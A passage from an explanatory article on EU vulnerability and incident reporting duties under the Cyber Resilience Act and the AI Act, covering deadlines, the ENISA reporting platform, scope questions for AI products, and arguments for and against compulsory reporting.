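Article 14, which has applied since 11 September 2026, covers actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents. A vulnerability is actively exploited if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. An incident is severe if it affects or could affect a product's ability to protect important data or functions, or if it could let malicious code into the product or its users' systems.

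| Report | Actively exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 24 hours of becoming aware |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of becoming aware |
| Final report | Within 14 days after a fix or workaround is available | Within one month after the fuller notification |

The EU's legal database lists the Act as changed, but the current consolidated text is dated 20 November 2024, the day the Act was first published. This suggests a correction rather than a later amendment. The European Commission's July 2026 guidance did not change any obligations or dates either, according to *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026) on cyberresilienceact.eu, an unofficial guide to the Act. The Commission considers a manufacturer aware once an initial assessment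 has given it a reasonable degree of certainty.

Article 14 also covers older products, even those the manufacturer no longer supports. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* explains that the duty to report depends on what the manufacturer knows, so it doesn't have to search its old products for vulnerabilities.

The manufacturer files one notification on a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The notification normally goes at the same time to ENISA and to one national computer security incident response team (CSIRT), usually in the country where the manufacturer makes most of its decisions about product security. A manufacturer with no main establishment in the EU reports in the country of its authorised representative. If it has no representative, the country depends on its importers, then its distributors, then its users.

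The first team must pass the notification without delay to the teams in the other countries where the manufacturer has said the product is available. If a German company sells an inference server in Germany, France and Poland, the German team informs the French and Polish teams. Each team gives its national market authority the information it needs to enforce the Act. The manufacturer must inform affected users, and the teams may do so if the manufacturer is too slow.

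Competitors are not among the recipients. If two companies sell servers with the same copied code and attackers break into only one of them, the other company may not hear about the attack.

A national team could still warn the second company. The EU's 2022 directive on network security, known as NIS2, makes these teams responsible for coordinating the disclosure of flaws, including those that affect several organisations. ENISA might also notice the same flaw in reports from different countries. Both possibilities depend on someone recognising that the flaw is shared.

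### An inference server and a chatbot

A company that sells an inference server for customers to install on their own machines falls under the Act, because the server is software that connects to a network and the company supplies it commercially. If the company learns that attackers have used a pickle vulnerability to run commands on a customer's server, it has 24 hours to send the early warning.

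A project that gives the same server away usually has no such duty. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that free software counts as placed on the market if its supplier uses it to make money from other products or services, or requires personal data for purposes other than improving the software. Offering paid support separately is not enough to place the software on the market. A company that builds the free server into a paid product is responsible for that product.

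A chatbot available only through a website is usually outside the Act, because it runs on the provider's computers and users receive no software to run themselves. NIS2 covers cloud services instead and has its own rules on reporting incidents.

The answer changes if the provider also offers a phone app. The Act covers the app and any remote processing that the manufacturer developed and that the app needs to work. A chatbot app cannot work without its model, so the Act presumably covers the hosted service too. It is less clear whether the provider would have to report an attack that affected only website users.

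Whether the model is rented also matters. If the small company behind the furniture shop's assistant sold it as an installed program, the Act would cover that program, but not the rented model as part of the program, because another company developed the hosting service.

Even in a product that the Act covers, a model's behaviour may not count as a vulnerability. The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness that "can be exploited by a cyber threat". As with the US definition that CISA uses, Mara's spreadsheet attack probably fits, a jailbreak is a doubtful case, and a biased model doesn't fit. It is also unclear whether downloadable model weights count as software, because the Act defines software as computer code and weights are numbers.

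### The first weeks of the platform

ENISA opened the platform on the day the reporting duty began. Shortly before, ComplexDiscovery noted that the agency had not yet published the platform's address. There seems to be no public count of the reports received, so the early evidence covers how the platform works, not whether it helps.

ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, updated on 15 October 2026, describes several limits of the reporting platform. It is in English only, and companies can't connect their own software to it, so someone has to enter each report by hand. The platform also sets the deadline for the fuller notification at 48 hours after the early warning, although the law allows 72 hours from when the company became aware. A company that sent its early warning after two hours would see its next report marked overdue 22 hours too soon. ENISA plans to correct this.

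The platform accepts only compulsory reports from manufacturers, which is a bigger limit for flaws found before an attack. Article 15 allows anyone to report any vulnerability in a covered product voluntarily, but ENISA has not yet built this function. Mara would have to contact a national team directly. If she used the platform, the team might mark her report as invalid.

### What the AI Act adds

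The EU's AI Act of 2024 also covers hosted services. Under Article 55, developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" (broadly, the most capable models) must report serious incidents and possible remedies to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay, and to national authorities where appropriate. This duty has applied since August 2025.

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report a serious incident to national authorities within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for systems that the law lists by their use, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that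 already have their own safety rules. In practice, reporting under Article 73 should start on the same dates.

Both articles require a report only after a serious incident, meaning one that has directly or indirectly led to death or serious damage to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious damage to property or the environment. A developer has to report a jailbreak if someone uses it to prepare a poison and people die. But if a researcher finds the same jailbreak in five companies' models before anyone uses it, none of the five has to report it under these articles.

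The definition covers some flaws that security law does not. For example, a hiring system that illegally discriminates against a group could cause a serious incident without any attacker. The provider would report the incident to the authorities, but neither article requires the provider to warn other companies whose systems might discriminate in the same way.

The reporting duty in Article 14 of the Cyber Resilience Act begins slightly earlier, because an incident can count as severe if it is merely capable of causing damage. Still, it probably would not have required anyone to report the ShadowMQ vulnerabilities, because nobody is known to have exploited them. Of the duties discussed here, only the one in Article 13(6) begins when a company finds a flaw.

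An attack on an AI product could fall under both laws. According to the minutes of the European Commission's *5th Meeting of the Expert Group* (2026), the Commission is preparing guidance on how the two laws apply together, including on incident reporting, and tentatively aims to adopt it by the end of 2026.

### How a European standard gains legal weight

The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to handle vulnerabilities effectively and have a policy on coordinated disclosure, but leaves many of the details to standards. The Commission asks European standards organisations to write these standards, assesses the drafts, and publishes references to the ones it accepts in the EU's Official Journal.

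Once the standard is published, authorities must presume that a company following it meets the requirements it covers. Companies may use other methods, but they must show that those methods meet the requirements. A company that followed a standard on vulnerability handling would still have to comply with Article 14, because the presumption covers only the Act's security requirements.

No standard had reached this stage by 27 July 2026, according to cyberresilienceact.eu. In June, the European Commission was still discussing comments on the draft standard for vulnerability handling, which it considered strategically important. The Commission must try to take existing international standards into account, so the ISO standards on disclosure may influence the final version.

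NIST's guidance on AI flaws isn't legally binding, and NIST can't fine a company that ignores it. Under the European Act, the fine for breaching the security requirements or Articles 13 and 14 can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the limit is €50 million. However, Article 14 applies earlier than the article on fines, which takes effect in December 2027, so a company that misses an Article 14 deadline before then may avoid a fine.

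A European standard could therefore do more than a NIST document to make companies pass on warnings. It could specify, for example, how a manufacturer should look for the same flaw in related code. But a standard can't create a general duty to warn competitors when the Act contains none.

### Do compulsory reports make users safer?

Critics of compulsory reporting can point out that a manufacturer may have to report a flaw to the authorities weeks before it has a fix. If a report reached 27 national teams and ENISA, and each independently had a 99% chance of keeping it secret (a made-up figure), the chance of a leak would be about 25%. A government might also want to use the flaw for spying, and Articles 14 to 17 of the Act don't expressly forbid a national team from sharing a report with an intelligence service.

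The limited scope of Article 14 partly answers the first concern. At least one attacker already knows about an exploited vulnerability, so it is no longer completely secret. The early warning requires little technical detail, and the fuller notification requires only the general nature of the vulnerability and the attack. A leaked report could still help other attackers, but probably less than leaked attack code would.

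The European Parliament and Council also included several safeguards:

- The first national team may delay passing on a report for justified security reasons, including while the parties to a coordinated disclosure are working on a fix. It must explain the delay to ENISA.
- In particularly exceptional cases, ENISA at first receives only general information. The manufacturer can request this if, for example, wider sharing would create an imminent high risk.
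- ENISA must have strict rules for sharing information about unfixed flaws only with those who need it.
- ENISA adds a flaw to the European vulnerability database only after a fix or workaround is available, and with the manufacturer's agreement.

These safeguards limit how far a report spreads, but the manufacturer still has to tell the first national team. A delay that protects a secret also leaves other countries without a warning. The Commission must report by 11 September 2028 on how such delays have affected the platform.

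Small companies may struggle with the 24-hour deadline while they are still investigating an attack. ENISA surveyed small and medium-sized companies in early 2026 and found that they were weakest at incident response and long-term product management. The smallest companies must still send an early warning, but the Act exempts them from fines if it is late.

The argument for compulsory reporting is that some companies would otherwise stay silent. A manufacturer may fear bad publicity or see no benefit in warning anyone, even though its customers could disconnect a server or restrict access if they knew about an attack. Voluntary schemes miss such companies, but Article 14 requires them to tell both their users and the authorities.

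Extending that duty to every unexploited flaw would be much harder to justify. It would cover discoveries like Mara's, but would also give governments a large collection of flaws that attackers may not know about. Article 13(6) carries less risk because the report goes to someone who can repair the component. A similar duty to tell a coordinator when a flaw probably affects competitors could close part of the remaining gap, provided the coordinator warned only the companies that needed to act.
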